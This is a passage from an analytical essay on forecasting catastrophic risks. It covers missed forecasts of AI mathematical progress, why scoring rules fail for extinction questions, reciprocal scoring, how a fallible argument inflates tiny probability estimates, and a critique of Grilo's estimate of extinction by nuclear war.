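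LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution, so the late-2030s forecast doesn't show when the experts expected this to happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that at least two years must pass after publication, and that the only prize so far took seven. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The Clay Institute's president has also pointed out that its rules date from before AI, and it has not decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann hypothesis, as the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

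So the question is still open, but the answer for 2027 is almost certainly "no". The experts' 10% for that date was probably too high, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026.

To see how surprised the experts should be, we have to convert their answer into a chance of a solution in the first year. A "yes" by the end of 2030 requires publication by the end of 2028, about 3.3 years after the survey. If the experts were certain that the institute would accept a correct proof on time, their 20% implies a first-year chance of 1 − 0.8^(1/3.3), or 6.5%. If they thought timely acceptance only 50% likely, it implies a 40% chance of a solution by the end of 2028, and 14% in the first year. Either way, the forecast was a miss, but a much smaller one than "60% by 2040" suggests.

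Forecasters did better on a differently worded question. In late November 2025, the forecast on a Metaculus question by isinlor (2020) was a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem. That question doesn't ask about the date, and people's errors were mostly about the date.

These misses are a reason to distrust old forecasts of what AI can do and to give rapid progress more weight in a catastrophe estimate, but they don't justify multiplying every probability about AI by a correction factor. The surprises came on tests and in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The chance of disaster, given rapid progress, depends on other things, such as what people let AI control and how well safeguards work. The misses are also closely related, so ten of them are far less evidence than ten independent errors would be.

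They imply even less about other risks. The forecasters who underestimated AI in the XPT were too optimistic about clean energy. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. An analyst therefore has no general habit of expecting too little change to correct for, and no reason here to raise or lower a forecast of nuclear war.

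### Scoring forecasts of extinction

With most questions, a forecaster who wants a good score should report what they believe. Extinction questions break this link, because nobody will be there to collect the penalty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of extinction is p and reports r. The Brier penalty is r² if humanity survives. If it doesn't, there is no score. The average penalty is then

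(1 − p) × r²,

which is lowest at r = 0 whatever the value of p. The logarithmic score has the same defect, since −(1 − p) ln(1 − r) is also lowest at zero. Metaculus users who joked about entering the lowest possible number had done the calculation correctly.

Forecasts of disasters that leave survivors don't have this problem, but such disasters are so rare that the scores carry little information. If the true probability is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% will have an average Brier penalty only 0.00008 higher than one who says 1%. A single careless answer on an ordinary question would add more to a forecaster's total penalty than thousands of such differences.

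Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. If the penalty is (r − m)², where r is the forecaster's answer and m is the median of another group, the forecaster does best by reporting their expected value of m. The organisers can pay the reward as soon as the other group has answered, and entering zero is no longer the best strategy unless the forecaster expects the other group to do the same.

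The method's weakness is that it rewards agreement, which is useful only if the other group is likely to reach the truth. Someone who privately believes 5% but expects the other group to say 1% has an incentive to enter 1%. If both groups know that 5% is the famous figure, they can agree on it without doing any work. This is less likely if the groups can't talk to each other, but they may have read the same articles. The method's success on short-range questions is encouraging, but a group of superforecasters was already known to be a good guide on those questions, and nobody knows whether that is true for extinction.

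Shorter-term questions on which the two sides disagree offer a partial check. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If the answer is yes, an analyst who trusts both sides equally should raise their trust in the experts on this subject from 50% to 90%. If it is no, that trust should fall only to 48%. Most early tests of this kind will end in "no" and so change the analyst's trust very little.

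### When a tiny estimate rests on a fallible argument

Reports on unlikely disasters sometimes give a probability of one in a billion or less. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a number is only the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. By the law of total probability,

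P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the report gives P(X|A), the probability of the disaster if its argument is sound, as one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the disaster would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if it were. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the estimate. This makes up nearly all of the total, which is about a thousand times the report's figure.

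One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, though most came from rounding and copying.

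"Probing the Improbable" divides the ways an argument can fail into its theory, its model and its calculations. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of its theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet from inside.

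Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, one analysis put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk.

The argument was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, when people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Two researchers noticed this after the accelerator had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, the estimated risk was even lower, below one in a trillion. So a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and P(X|not A) may be very small.

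A mistake in the argument behind a forecast of 8% could have made it too high or too low. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is worthless, and the risk would then be somewhere between 1% and 20%, the corrected figure lies between 6.6% and 10.4%. A forecast of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion but too low by far more, so doubt raises the average.

The correction doesn't forbid every action either. Dropping a pencil might destroy the world through some unknown mechanism, but not dropping it might do so too, and these possibilities cancel out. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the overall probability of catastrophe is still about one in ten million.

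The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example above, this would bring the total back down to about two in a billion. In practice, two arguments usually share some of their theory, so the gain is smaller.

### Grilo's estimate of extinction by nuclear war

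In 2024 Grilo estimated that the yearly probability of a nuclear war causing human extinction was 5.93 × 10⁻¹², about one in 170 billion. The XPT superforecasters' estimate for the years to 2050 is equivalent to 3.57 × 10⁻⁶ a year, about 600,000 times as high.

Grilo got the number by combining two estimates. One extrapolates from deaths in past wars since 1400 and gives 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year for any war. The other is a chain:

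- a nuclear weapon detonated in war, 1.31% a year
- too little food for everyone worldwide, given such a detonation, 4.22%
- human extinction, given too little food, one in a million

These multiply to 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the geometric mean of the two estimates is 5.93 × 10⁻¹². Their arithmetic mean is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 47 times as high, so the pooling rule matters even if the inputs are right.

Varying the inputs of the chain shows that the third step could raise the result the most. Its probability could rise a million-fold before reaching 100%, while the first step's could rise at most 76-fold and the second's 24-fold. Grilo based the third step on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a one in a million chance of extinction in a given year. One critic called this a non sequitur, because that is the risk in an average year and the chain needs the risk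 after a worldwide famine. Grilo's reasoning would imply that nuclear war adds nothing to the normal risk of extinction.

Grilo replied that humanity is safer than other mammals in normal times and would be as vulnerable as a typical species only if food ran out. That explains the apparent inconsistency but doesn't support the number itself. If that number were one in a thousand, the chain would give 5.5 × 10⁻⁷.

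Several critics made the argument about flawed models. One imagined a random-digit program whose first 200 outputs are all zeros. If the program works as intended, the chance of this is 10⁻²⁰⁰, so a bug is a far more likely explanation. The same critic added that anyone who sees a 10% chance that the true risk is above 0.001% must put the overall probability at 0.0001% or more, even if they are confident that the risk is otherwise zero.

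Grilo replied that the one-in-a-million figure was already meant to cover unknown dangers, and that the result would have been far lower without it. Grilo also argued that the estimate would have to miss 99.9998% of the risk for the superforecasters to be right. A third reply was that ten of the XPT's 161 forecasters had given exactly zero for extinction by nuclear war, though some of them may just have rounded down or answered zero because of how the question would be scored.

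When a model gives a tiny risk, we should expect almost all of the remaining risk to lie outside it, as with the random digits, so the 99.9998% is not a strong objection. Giving the superforecasters' figure a weight of only 1%, and Grilo's 99%, produces an estimate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, about 6,000 times Grilo's.

Grilo's better point is that, without some limit, the argument would also reject very low probabilities that are clearly justified. The human body is complicated too, yet nobody should put the chance of a person naturally growing ten metres tall as high as one in a million. A critic answered that for human height we have billions of observations and independent physical reasons, such as the load that bones can carry. For nuclear war, the evidence is a few centuries of mostly conventional wars. The critic would not trust a curve fitted to fewer than a thousand data points to rule out chances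 of one in a million.

The critics are right that 5.93 × 10⁻¹² is too low to use as a probability. Such confidence would need support from independent lines of evidence, and both of Grilo's estimates extrapolate far beyond anything that has happened. But the superforecasters' figure may be too high, since few people can tell one in a million from one in a hundred million, and the critics offered no model of their own. Anyone who wants a number has to defend a value for P(X|not A), and nobody in the discussion did.

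The dispute hardly matters for expected deaths. With 8 billion people, Grilo's figure adds 0.05 expected deaths a year and the superforecasters' adds about 29,000. Grilo's estimate for famine after a nuclear war was 496,000 a year, so even the higher figure would add only 6%. The choice between Grilo's figure and the superforecasters' becomes important if the loss also includes future generations. The second objection then is that a nuclear war could also raise later risks that Grilo's chain doesn't cover, for example by releasing stocks of biological weapons or by leaving dictatorships in control of advanced AI.
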